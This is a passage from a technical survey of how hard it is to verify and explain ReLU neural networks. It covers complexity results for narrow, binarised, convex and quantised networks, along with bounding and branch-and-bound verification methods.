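Approximation is sometimes much easier than exact calculation. For a network with one hidden layer, no biases and only positive output weights, calculating the exact Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance is W[1]-hard in d. But Froese and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that replaces the n hidden units with about d log d/ε² new ones and, with high probability, changes the constant by a factor of at most 1 + ε. Region listing can then be applied to the smaller network, so n no longer appears in the part of the running time that is exponential in d. The restriction to positive output weights matters because,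 for general networks, approximating the largest output within any constant factor is as hard in d as deciding whether it is positive.

### From one hidden layer to two

Some questions, such as whether the network outputs zero everywhere, are easy with one hidden layer and hard with two. With one hidden layer, the graph of the function can bend only along the hyperplanes where units switch, and a bend can disappear only if other units with the same hyperplane cancel it. We can therefore group the units by hyperplane and add up their contributions. The function is zero everywhere exactly when no bends remain and the leftover linear part is zero. In the example network, h₂ and h₃ both switch along the line x₂ = 0. Together they contribute max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) = x₂, which has no bend.

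The same grouping determines whether a numerical output depends on a given real-valued input. The output is independent of the input exactly when that input has zero weight in the linear part and in every remaining bend. So for networks with one hidden layer and unrestricted real inputs, this part of the dependency graph takes polynomial time to compute.

The method fails with two hidden layers because the second layer's units can switch along broken lines. Adding one ReLU unit after the clique network gives a function that is positive somewhere if there is a clique and zero everywhere otherwise. Froese and colleagues conclude that detecting a nonzero function is W[1]-hard in d for networks with two hidden layers. Detecting whether a function depends on a given input is also hard, because testing each input of this function would reveal whether a clique exists. The function is zero far from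 the origin, so if it is positive anywhere, it must depend on at least one input.

The difficulty of checking injectivity, the property that different inputs always give different outputs, changes in a similar way. For one hidden layer and d inputs, an earlier algorithm by Froese and co-workers takes (d + 1)^d times a polynomial in the size of the network, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d. With five inputs, the first factor is 7,776 however many units the layer has.

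With more layers, testing injectivity becomes at least as hard as testing for positive outputs. Let f be a network whose output might be positive somewhere. Froese and colleagues add an input t and build a network that outputs x unchanged, together with

t − 2 max(0, t) + 2 max(0, t − f(x)).

Where f(x) is zero or negative, this expression increases with t, so different values of t give different outputs. Where f(x) is positive, it rises until t = 0, falls until t = f(x), and then rises again, so different values of t can give the same output. If f(x) = 1, for example, t = −1 and t = 1 both give −1. The new network is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive. It has one more layer than f, so finding a failure of injectivity is W[L−2]-hard for networks with L ≥ 3 layers.

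### One input and many layers

Region listing takes polynomial time when both the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed. Fixing only the number of layers is not enough, since the 3-SAT encoding needs just one hidden layer. Fixing only the number of inputs is not enough either, since Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether an output can be positive is NP-hard for single-input networks whose depth can grow.

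Their network extracts several numbers from the digits of a single input. In base 10, for example, the input 472 can represent the three choices 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer has a pair of ReLU units for each of the thresholds 100, 200, ..., 900. The difference between the outputs of a pair is 0 for inputs up to 0.5 below the threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards. For the input 472, four of these differences are 1, so their sum is the first digit. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, and the next layer uses the thresholds 10, 20, ..., 90 to find the 7. After one layer per digit, the rest of the network treats the digits as separate inputs and can check whether they satisfy a formula as before. If the formula has no solution, the checking part never gives a positive output, whatever values it receives, so inputs that are not whole numbers cannot produce a false positive.

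Surjectivity is an exception. Froese and co-workers showed earlier that biases do not affect whether a network with one output can produce every real number, so they can be removed. Without biases, a network with one input computes a function that is a straight line on each side of zero. It is therefore surjective exactly when its outputs at 1 and −1 have opposite signs, which can be checked with two runs at any depth. With two inputs and unlimited depth, surjectivity is NP-hard again.

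### Four real-valued units per layer

A network's width is the largest number of units in any hidden layer. Even very narrow networks can be hard to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that reachability is NP-complete for real-valued networks even when they have four inputs and width at most four.

The proof simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Two numbers encode everything about the machine at a given moment, one for the tape to the left of the current position and the other for the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape. Each bit of the tape becomes a base-4 digit, where 0 is written as 1 and 1 is written as 3. For example, the bits 0, 1 become 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

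With the base-4 digits 1 and 3, every valid number lies either between 1/4 and 1/2 or between 3/4 and 1, so a ReLU function can go from 0 to 1 inside the gap and give the correct bit on both sides. Binary digits would not work, because 0.0111... and 0.1 are the same number in base 2, and because the first binary digit jumps at 1/2, while a ReLU network's output is continuous. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit moves the tape along one place. In the example, 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4, which encodes the remaining bit.

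A third unit provides working space, and three units are enough to simulate the machine on valid encodings. The fourth deals with all the other inputs. A verifier's input region is typically a box, and a box contains many numbers with the digits 0 and 2, on which the simulation could go wrong and reach the target by accident. The network can't convert such inputs into valid ones, because every continuous function from a box to the set of valid encodings is constant. Instead it checks each digit just before using it. If x is the number at the front of the tape, multiplied by 4, the check is

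max(0, 3 − x − max(0, 5 − 2x − max(0, 2 − x + max(0, 1 − x)))).

This is 0 when x is between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and positive for other values between 0 and 4, such as 0.5 at x = 2.5. The fourth unit stores the largest value so far, and the target region requires it to be 0. An input therefore reaches the target exactly when the machine accepts the tape that the input encodes. Deciding whether a machine accepts any tape within a given number of steps is NP-complete.

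Each step of the machine adds more layers, so depth has the role that the number of inputs had in the 3-SAT encoding. If the same block of layers runs repeatedly, as when a network controls a vehicle and each new position becomes its next input, the problem can become much harder. Bournez and colleagues show that reachability is NEXP-complete when the time limit is written in binary, since the limit can then be exponentially larger than the network. NEXP allows exponential time where NP allows polynomial time, and its complete problems are provably not in P. With no time limit, reachability is undecidable.

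They also prove NP-completeness at width 6 for sigmoid, tanh and other smooth activations, if small errors in the output are acceptable. For ReLU networks, they cite a companion paper for hardness at width 3 and list width 2 as open. Verification at width 1 takes polynomial time.

Bournez and colleagues conclude from these results that the computation needed for verification grows with depth and not with width, which is true as long as the width stays fixed. In general, either depth or width can make a network hard to verify, as the 3-SAT encoding shows with its single wide layer.

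### Binarised networks

In a binarised network, all weights and unit outputs are −1 or +1, but the biases can be any numbers. Each unit therefore outputs +1 when at least R of its inputs have the same sign as their weights, where R depends on the bias. Marzouk and colleagues used this property to determine which aspects of a network's shape make exact SHAP scores, the credit shares defined earlier, hard to compute.

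Computing the scores is NP-hard even with only one hidden layer, because one layer is enough to encode any 3-SAT formula. Limiting the width makes the problem easier. An algorithm can go through the inputs one at a time and track, for each of the W units in the first hidden layer, how many inputs so far have matched the sign of their weights, stopping each count at R. There are roughly R^W combinations of counts, however many inputs there are. The final counts determine the first layer's outputs, which determine the network's decision. A table of how many input settings lead to each combination therefore gives the exact number of settings the network accepts, and building it takes one table update per input instead of 2^n runs of the network.

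Marzouk and colleagues do essentially this with a tensor train, a chain of small arrays, one for each input, whose product gives the network's output. Building the chain takes R^W steps times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs. Computing SHAP scores from the chain then takes polynomial time. R can't usefully exceed the number of inputs to a unit, so for a fixed width the total time is polynomial, which puts the problem in XP with width as the parameter. If R is also a parameter, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

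There is no reason to expect R to be small after ordinary training. A unit with 1,000 inputs and no bias has R = 500. With five such units, R^W is about 3 × 10^13, whereas with R = 10 it would be 100,000. Marzouk and colleagues describe a limit on R as a limit on sparsity, and cite Jia and Rinard, who kept R small during training to speed up verification.

### Few states or long numbers

Narrow networks are thus easy to analyse when binarised and hard when real-valued. The first result is about SHAP and the second about reachability, but they can be compared. As explained earlier, SHAP scores can be used to find a network's average output, so a fast method for computing them on narrow binarised networks also decides whether such a network accepts any input.

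The likely explanation is how much information a layer can pass on. Four binary units have only 16 possible combinations of outputs, while four real-valued units can pass on numbers of any length. The hardness proof at width 4 relies on this to store a whole tape in two real-valued units.

In an additive model, each component depends on a single input. Bassan and colleagues studied additive models whose components are ReLU networks, and asked how hard it is to check whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason for a decision. If every input has only a few possible values, checking takes polynomial time, because one can try all the values of each input separately. If the inputs are real numbers, checking is coNP-complete. It is also coNP-hard if the inputs are whole numbers with many digits, so the hardness does not require continuous inputs.

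The hard cases combine long numbers with enough layers to separate the digits and make each one affect the result. Long numbers alone are not enough. Bassan and colleagues found that if the components are smooth curves made of cubic pieces, the check takes polynomial time even for real inputs. A layer of width 1 can also pass on a long number, but verification at width 1 is easy because each layer applies a function that only rises or only falls, so a single output is at its highest and lowest at the two extremes of one weighted sum. A network with one input and one hidden layer of n units is also easy to verify because it has at most n + 1 regions.

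If the explanation is right, rounding should help. If four units pass on 8-bit numbers, there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible states between layers. A program could work out which of them are reachable one layer at a time, in time proportional to the depth. With 64-bit numbers there are up to 2^256 states, far too many to list. Even so, the Turing machine construction would soon fail on ordinary hardware, because every move along the tape multiplies any rounding error by 4, and a standard 64-bit floating-point number holds only 26 base-4 digits.

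### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

When there are many questions to answer about one network, it can be worth using knowledge compilation, which translates the network once into a form that makes each question easy. A common target is the ordered binary decision diagram, which tests 0/1 inputs in a fixed order and follows a branch for each value until it reaches a decision. The reduced form merges identical parts and omits any test whose two branches lead to the same place. The inputs it still tests are exactly those that affect the decision for some setting of the others. Counting the input settings that lead to "yes" takes one pass through the diagram.

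All these operations are fast relative to the size of the diagram, so the difficulty depends on how large the diagram is. For a binarised network, the table of counts from the SHAP argument bounds this size. After any number of inputs have been processed, the diagram needs at most one branching point for each combination of counts, or roughly R^W. Narrow networks with small R therefore have small diagrams. Wide networks may have large ones, and no polynomial-time algorithm can compile all wide networks unless P = NP.

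*Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (Bertossi and León, 2023) translates a binarised network into a list of clauses, turns the clauses into a more compact generalisation of the decision diagram, and then converts that into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The second step takes time exponential only in the treewidth of the graph that links any two variables sharing a clause. In the final circuit, the parts that feed an AND gate share no variables, and the parts that feed an OR gate are never true together. If the network's inputs are random and independent, multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates therefore gives the probability of a "yes".

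The worked example is a network with three hidden units and three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, that accepts when at most one input is true. The circuit splits this into two cases: either x₁ is true and the others are both false, or x₁ is false and the others are not both true. If the inputs are independent fair coin tosses, these cases have probabilities 1/8 and 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so the network accepts with probability 1/2.

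The example also shows that the output need not depend on every unit wired to it. The output unit takes a majority vote among h₁, h₂ and the negation of h₃. Unit h₂ is on when at least two inputs are false, and h₃ is on when at least two are true, so h₂ and the negation of h₃ always have the same value. Together they form a majority, so h₁ never affects the output, even though its weight is as large as the others.

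Bertossi and León trained a network with 13 binary inputs and 13 hidden units to predict whether house prices in a Californian district were above average. Producing a formula of 2,391 clauses took 1.3 hours, and turning it into a circuit of 18,671 gates and inputs took less than a second. Calculating all the SHAP scores for 100 districts then took 4.2 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours when they applied the SHAP formula directly to the network. Including compilation time, using the circuit for 100 districts took less time than using the direct method for 20.

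The comparison overstates the circuit's advantage, because 13 binary inputs have only 8,192 settings, so a plain table of the network's decisions would have fewer entries than the circuit has nodes. With that table, finding all the averages in the SHAP formula for one district takes 3^13, or about 1.6 million, look-ups, so a well-written program should need much less than 7.7 hours for 100 districts. The formula given to the compiler had a treewidth of 12, the highest possible for 13 variables, so the compiler had no sparse structure to exploit. With 50 inputs, the table would have about 10^15 entries, and compilation would be worthwhile only if the network's weights allowed a much smaller circuit.

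## How the values of the weights change the difficulty

Networks of the same shape can differ greatly in how hard they are to analyse. If all the weights are zero, for example, the output is constant and every question about it is trivial. Among less drastic restrictions, small whole-number weights make a single threshold unit easy to analyse, and nonnegative weights make some questions easy at any depth. Rounding the weights or adding random noise to them helps much less than one might expect. Most of what is known about how ordinary training affects the difficulty comes from measurement, because there are few theorems about trained weights.

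### Small whole-number weights

The earlier threshold unit with weights 6, 10, 18 and 1 depends on its last input, d, exactly when some subset of {3, 5, 9} adds up to a target T. A list of n numbers has 2^n subsets, but if the numbers are small, many subsets must have the same sum. Dynamic programming therefore records the reachable sums instead of the subsets that produce them.

| Numbers considered so far | Reachable sums |
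|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 0, 3, 5, 8 |
| 3, 5 and 9 | 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14, 17 |

Each row contains the sums in the previous row, plus those same sums with the new number added. The last row includes 14 but not 13, so d matters when T = 14 but not when T = 13. Building the table takes time proportional to the number of inputs times the range of possible sums. With 100 weights between 1 and 1,000, there are at most 100,001 sums, so the table takes about 10 million steps, whereas trying every subset would mean checking about 1.3 × 10^30 of them. With 40-digit weights, the range is about 10^42, and the table is no faster than trying every subset.

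The method also works for inputs with larger weights. If a unit outputs 1 when its weighted sum reaches t, an input with positive weight w can change the output exactly when the other inputs can produce a sum from t − w to t − 1. When T = 13, the unit's threshold is 27 and input a has weight 6. The other inputs can produce sums of 0, 1, 10, 11, 18, 19, 28 and 29. None of these is from 21 to 26, so a cannot change the output.

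This method fails for networks with hidden layers, because a separate table for each hidden unit gives the sums that unit can reach, but not the combinations that several units can reach together. In the network that computes the larger of two inputs, for example, h₂ and h₃ can each be on, but never at the same time. A joint table would record the combinations, but its size can grow exponentially with the number of units. Small weights do not prevent this. In the 3-SAT encoding by Soltanalian, all weights lie between −1 and 1 and no hidden unit has more than three incoming connections.

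Deep networks can also produce the effect of large weights even when each weight is limited to a small value. Suppose all weights are 1 and every hidden layer has two units, each of which adds the two outputs of the previous layer. A positive input then doubles at every layer after the first, so a network with 100 hidden layers and an output unit multiplies it by 2^100.

### Nonnegative weights

In an input-convex network, the weights applied directly to the inputs can have either sign, but all later weights are at least 0. The output is then a convex function, meaning its slope never decreases along a straight line. This is because ReLU units and sums with nonnegative weights both preserve convexity.

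The smallest output is easy to find when increasing a hidden unit's value h can never lower the output. A single linear program can then find it, with the equation h = max(0, z) for each unit replaced by the two inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. These allow h to be too large, but that cannot lower the output, so the minimum is still correct. Minimising the output of a general ReLU network is NP-hard.

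The largest output is still hard to find. Soltanalian describes a network with one input for each vertex of a graph and two hidden units for each edge. For an edge between vertices i and j, the two units compute |xᵢ − xⱼ|, and the output adds up these values with weights of 1, so the network is input-convex. When inputs range from 0 to 1, some setting with every input at 0 or 1 maximizes the output. This setting splits the vertices into two groups, and the output equals the number of edges between them. Finding the split with the most such edges is the NP-hard problem Max-Cut. So for input-convex networks, checking whether an output can fall to a given level takes polynomial time, but checking whether it can rise to a given level is NP-complete.

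For the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible rate of change, the difficulty depends on how one measures distance. Let f₀ be the network with all its biases set to 0. Removing the biases does not change the constant of an input-convex network, and the constant for L_p distance is the largest value of f₀ on vectors of L_p length at most 1. A convex function on a shape with flat sides is largest at one of the corners:

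- For p = 1, which adds up the changes in all the inputs, the shape has 2d corners when there are d inputs. Each corner has one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0.
- For p = ∞, which takes the largest single change, the shape is a cube with 2^d corners.

Froese and colleagues solve one linear program per corner, so computing the first constant takes polynomial time and computing the second is fixed-parameter tractable in d. The result of each linear program equals the value of f₀ at that corner, so running the network there is enough.

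Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, give an example with three hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The function f has six linear regions, with slopes (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). The four corners for p = 1 give outputs of 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the constant is 2, which is the largest single slope. For p = ∞, the highest output is f(1, 1) = 4, which is the largest sum of two slopes.

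Evaluating f₀ at the corners for p = 1 also determines exactly which inputs affect an input-convex network of any depth, with two runs per input. Setting xᵢ to 1 and the other inputs to 0 makes f₀ equal to the steepest upward slope in xᵢ anywhere. Setting xᵢ to −1 instead gives the steepest downward slope. The output depends on xᵢ unless both values are 0. This test applies when the inputs can be any real numbers, because a smaller range may exclude the steepest region. If weights can have any sign, the problem is already hard with two hidden layers.

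For p strictly between 1 and ∞, including ordinary Euclidean distance, the set of vectors of length at most 1 is round and has no such finite list of corners. In 2026, several groups independently solved an open problem by proving the W[1]-hardness in d mentioned earlier for Euclidean distance and one hidden layer. Das and colleagues prove it for every rational p in this range by encoding Multicoloured Clique. For Euclidean distance, they give each colour two coordinates and each vertex of that colour a direction in the plane, such as (0, 1), (−3/5, 4/5) or (−4/5, 3/5). Some hidden units make f₀ peak exactly where every colour's coordinates point in one of these directions. Other units add a much smaller bonus for each pair of adjacent vertices, so the height of the highest peak determines whether there is a clique.

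Language models found the first versions of these reductions from fairly basic prompts, though Das and colleagues report that the proofs had gaps and took a lot of human work to clarify. They also claimed that listing regions is essentially optimal, but that claim relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it needs a new premise, as does the similar claim for general networks.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved the Euclidean case even when the first-layer weights are whole numbers and each unit has at most nine nonzero ones. They also showed that, unless FPT = W[1], no deterministic method can approximate the value to within a fraction ε, for every ε, in time g(d) times a polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε. The extra time needed for greater accuracy must therefore depend on the number of inputs. The running time of an algorithm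 by Cao, Qi and Wang, described by Das and colleagues, grows like (1/ε)^((d−1)/2). With ten inputs, reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% multiplies this factor by about 30,000.

### Rounded weights

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and many deployed networks use very few. As explained earlier, rounding should make narrow networks easier to analyse, but it does not help in general. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that reachability is still NP-complete for quantised networks, whose weights and calculations are rounded to a fixed width.

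Membership in NP is easier to prove here than for real numbers, because one can guess the bits of the input and run the network. To prove hardness, Alsmann and colleagues encode 3-SAT using simple numbers such as 0, 1/2 and 1. The sums in this encoding never exceed the number of clauses, so a formula with 1,000 clauses needs only about 10 bits for the whole-number part.

The kind of specification can make a larger difference. The specifications so far have been linear inequalities, but a bit-vector specification can also refer to individual bits and combine them with AND, OR and NOT. For example, it can require a whole-number output to be even by requiring the last bit to be 0. Alsmann and colleagues summarise the complexity of reachability as follows.

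| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Network already rounded to its final width | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, width given as part of the question | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, width given but exponent size constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, width given, no restriction | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

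PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. The PSPACE results arise because a bit width can be much larger than its description. A width of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, but gives each number a million bits, so an input to the network can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem.

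Alsmann and colleagues use the theorem on the length of solutions to linear programs to argue that, under linear specifications, a short input exists if any does. Conditions on individual bits can force long inputs. For example, suppose a network outputs both x and 2x as unsigned 8-bit integers, and every bit of one must be the opposite of the corresponding bit of the other. The only solution is 01010101 for x and 10101010 for 2x, or 85 and 170 in decimal. The same requirement for million-bit integers is just as short to write, but its solution has a million binary digits.

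A bit-vector formula with only bit conditions treats each bit position separately. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is only NP-complete, so bit conditions alone are not enough for PSPACE-hardness. A network's arithmetic links the positions, because doubling a number moves every bit one place to the left. A long number can then record the history of one memory cell in a computer, with one bit per time step, and the specification can require each step to follow correctly from the one before. A few such numbers can describe an exponentially long computation.

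The matching algorithm for fixed-point numbers avoids storing the long numbers. It guesses the activation pattern, then goes through the input and output one bit position at a time, keeping only the carries and some rounding information. Floating-point addition is harder to handle this way because it must first line up numbers with different exponents, possibly across very many bits. The exact complexity of the unrestricted floating-point case is still open.

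The PSPACE-hardness result comes from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), which concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the specification language rather than the rounding. PSPACE-hardness also requires a compact description of the bit width, because verification with bit-vector specifications is NP-complete too when the width is built into the network. Ordinary chips use at most 64 bits for most numbers, so NP-completeness is the more relevant result for them.

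Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that a guarantee proved under this assumption can fail when the network runs in rounded arithmetic.

### Random noise in the weights

The answers to some hard questions depend on an exact equality. The threshold unit, for example, depends on d only if some sum equals T exactly, so a slight change to a weight can reverse the answer. If every hard network were this sensitive, adding a little random noise to the weights would make verification easy.

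Smoothed analysis is a way to test this idea. An adversary chooses the worst possible instance, random noise changes it slightly, and one measures the average running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method solves linear programs quickly in practice despite being slow in the worst case.

Soltanalian considers verification after independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005), is added to every weight and bias. If NP is not contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial average running time for every starting network, even if the networks are limited to one hidden layer and starting weights between −1 and 1. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3.

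The proof uses the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula with m clauses:

1. **A large gap.** As before, the network's maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable, and it is NP-hard to distinguish this case from a maximum of at most 3m/10. A threshold of 19m/60 lies halfway between, with a margin of m/60 on each side.
2. **A limit on each parameter's effect.** For inputs between 0 and 1, changing a weight or bias by δ changes the output by at most 2δ. The network has about 14 parameters per clause. Adding up their separate limits shows that the noise changes the output, at any input, by a total that averages at most about 0.009m. The margin is about 0.017m.
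3. **Concentration.** The total is a sum of many independent terms, so its random variation grows only like √m, while the unused part of the margin grows like m. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). For 64 clauses this is about 0.03%.
4. **An algorithm for 3-SAT.** Encode the formula, add the noise and run the verifier, stopping it after 100 times its average running time. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1%, and imperfect sampling of the noise adds at most another 1%. The answer is therefore correct with probability well above 2/3, which would put every problem in NP into BPP.

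The first step is essential. If an unsatisfiable formula can have all but one of its clauses true, the margin stays at only 1/6 while the total noise grows with the network. Soltanalian illustrated this with networks made of up to 128 copies of an eight-clause block, measuring the noise level at which the proof's bound still guaranteed the answer in half of the trials. That level stayed near 0.0011 when every block had an unavoidable false clause. When only one block did, it fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 as blocks were added.

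The noise level in the theorem is also conservative. In further tests, Soltanalian found the exact maximum of each noisy block. With noise of 0.042, over 80 times the theorem's level, the answer stayed the same in about 70% of cases for one block and 99% for 128 blocks. At 0.063, the noise systematically shifted the maximum to one side, and adding blocks no longer brought the share of unchanged answers close to 100%.

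Hard networks are thus not just isolated points among all possible weights. But the theorem starts from networks that an adversary designed, not trained ones.

### Trained weights

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied both random and trained networks. Their theorem is about random weights. For a network with N units in total and d inputs, where N is at least d, the expected number of linear regions in a large enough cube is at most the cube's volume times

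(TN)^d / d!.

The constant T depends on how steep the units' functions can be and how closely the biases can cluster. The number of layers does not appear in the formula. Hanin and Rolnick also argue informally that the average number over all inputs should be about N^d/d!, as it is for one hidden layer. The table compares this estimate with the upper bound from the previous section, for three hidden layers of 100 units.

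| Inputs | Typical number of regions, N^d/d! | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45,000 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 7.3 × 10^39 |

The typical numbers of regions are far smaller, but they still grow quickly with the number of inputs. When there are more inputs than units, the theorem allows up to 2^N regions per unit of volume, so it gives no reason to think one could list the regions of an image classifier.

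Hanin and Rolnick tested experimentally whether training preserves this pattern. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count began near N²/2, fell slightly, then recovered, and never grew exponentially over 20 passes through the data. For three hidden layers of 20 units, N is 60 and N²/2 is 1,800, while the upper bound on the number of regions in a plane is about 9.4 million. Networks trained to memorise random labels also ended with roughly as many regions as they started with.

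Hanin and Rolnick argue that a network can have many regions only if its typical units switch on and off many times along a path through the input space. This requires very steep slopes or close coordination between slopes and biases, and gradient-based training seems unlikely to find either. They acknowledge that their proof does not guarantee that T stays small during training. Two-dimensional slices also give little information about the number of regions in the full 784-dimensional MNIST input space.

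Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, point out that the usual formulas give the same bound on the number of linear regions for every network of the same dimensions. Their estimates use the trained weights. One method samples activation patterns to get a lower bound that holds with high probability. It was much faster than exact counting and gave numbers of a similar order of magnitude.

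For verification, the number of units that can switch often matters more than the total number of units. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) calls a unit stable if it is always on or always off for the inputs in question. Suppose that x₁ is between 0 and 3 and x₂ is between 1 and 2 in the network that computes the larger of the two. Then h₂ is always on, h₃ is always off, and only h₁ can switch, so two linear programs cover every case instead of eight. With k unstable units, 2^k linear programs are enough, however many stable units there are.

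The share of stable units depends on the weights and the range of inputs. If each input can change by up to r from its current value, a first-layer unit's weighted sum can change by up to r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The unit is stable if this is less than the current sum's distance from 0. For example, with 784 weights of size 0.05 and r = 0.1, the sum can change by up to 3.92. If 90% of the weights are zero, it can change by only about 0.39. In the 3-SAT network, by contrast, every unit that encodes part of a clause can switch when the inputs range from 0 to 1.

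Training can therefore make a network easier to verify by encouraging small or zero weights. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) found that ordinary regularisation, which penalises large or unnecessary weights, made exact verification much more tractable. Adding a training objective that rewards stable units made it another 4 to 13 times faster. These speed-ups were measured on particular networks, and no theorem guarantees that such training leaves few unstable units.

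*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which studied networks for electric power systems, instead set a growing share of the weights to zero during retraining. This can reduce accuracy because training has fewer weights to adjust, but starting with a slightly larger network can compensate.

Retraining helps someone who can choose which network to deploy, but it does not help explain a network already in use, because the retrained network may depend on different inputs. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* makes the same objection to earlier methods that replaced stable units with purely linear ones in ways that changed the network. Its own method leaves the network unchanged and looks for units that become stable once the verifier has narrowed its search to part of the input range.

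## How verifiers bound and search a network

A verifier could check a condition on a network's outputs by solving a linear program for every activation pattern, but there are usually far too many patterns. Practical verifiers instead calculate bounds that cover many patterns at once, and divide the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

| Method | What it does | What it returns | Complete for ReLU networks? |
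|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample search | Runs the network on inputs chosen to break the condition | A counterexample or no answer | No |
| Interval bounds | Finds a lowest and highest value for each unit | A proof or no answer | No |
| Linear relaxation | Bounds each unit by linear formulas | A proof or no answer | No |
| Branch and bound | Splits the problem into cases and bounds each one | A proof or a counterexample | Yes, if it can split on every unit |
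| Mixed-integer programming | Adds a 0/1 variable for each unit that can switch | A proof or a counterexample | Yes |
| Satisfiability-based search | Guesses which units are on and records the combinations that fail | A proof or a counterexample | Yes |

The complete methods can still run out of time.

### Bounding the units

In the network y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1, the second unit is off when x is negative, so y = x + 1. Otherwise both units are on and y = 1. The true outputs therefore range from 0 to 1.

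Interval bounds give a wider range. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 2. An output of 2 would need x = 1 in the first unit and x ≤ 0 in the second, but the intervals do not encode the fact that both units have the same input x.

How much this matters depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes. For x in this range, 1 − max(0, −x) computes the same function, and its interval bounds are exactly 0 to 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theorems that generalise this example: a network with good interval bounds exists in principle, but constructing it is likely to be exponential.

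Linear relaxation keeps track of x. The first unit is always on, so it equals x + 1. The second unit, h, can switch. Its graph lies below the straight line (x + 1)/2, and above the line αx for any slope α from 0 to 1. Since y subtracts h, an upper bound on y uses the lower line:

y ≤ x + 1 − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α.

A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 2, which is no better than the interval bound. A slope of 1 gives an upper bound of 1, which is exact. The lower bound on y comes from the upper line and is (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0.

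In a deep network, a method called CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with one of its two bounding lines, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until only the inputs are left. It consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so it runs quickly on graphics processors (GPUs). The best slope for the lower line depends on which quantity is being bounded. Slope 1 is right for the upper bound on y, but it gives a lower bound of −1 on h itself, where slope 0 gives the correct value of 0. α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

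Memory is a practical limit for verifiers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations keep all weights and relaxation coefficients on a single GPU. They adapt two techniques used to train large models to spread the work over several GPUs.

Zonotopes are another form of linear relaxation. They represent every value in the network as a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. Weighted sums are exact in this form, and each unit that can switch adds one new variable for its approximation error. In the example, x is the variable e₁, and the second unit becomes 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂. Then y = 0.75 + 0.5e₁ − 0.25e₂, which lies between 0 and 1.5. The upper bound equals 2 − α for a slope of 1/2, because a zonotope encloses the unit between two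 parallel lines of that slope.

### Splitting into cases

Splitting the example at x = 0 also removes the need for approximation. In the left half the second unit is off and y = x + 1, and in the right half it is on and y = 1, so the bounds on y are exactly 0 and 1.

Splitting would not be enough with intervals alone. On a piece of width w in the right half, they only show that y lies between 1 − w and 1 + w. Cutting that half into ten equal pieces proves that y is at most 1.1, but no finite number of cuts proves that it is at most 1.

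Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. It bounds a case and drops it if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the case in two. A split can divide the range of one input or fix one unit as on or off. Splitting inputs works well when there are only a few, and splitting on units is usually better for images. Once every unit's state is fixed, a linear program gives an exact answer, so the method is complete. Good bounds often remove most cases early. The earlier proof that the network for the larger of two inputs cannot reach 1.2 when neither input is negative and they add up to at most 1 took eight guesses. Linear relaxation proves this without any splits, because it bounds the output by (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.

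Mixed-integer programming describes the whole search as one optimisation problem. If a unit's weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints on its output h are

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

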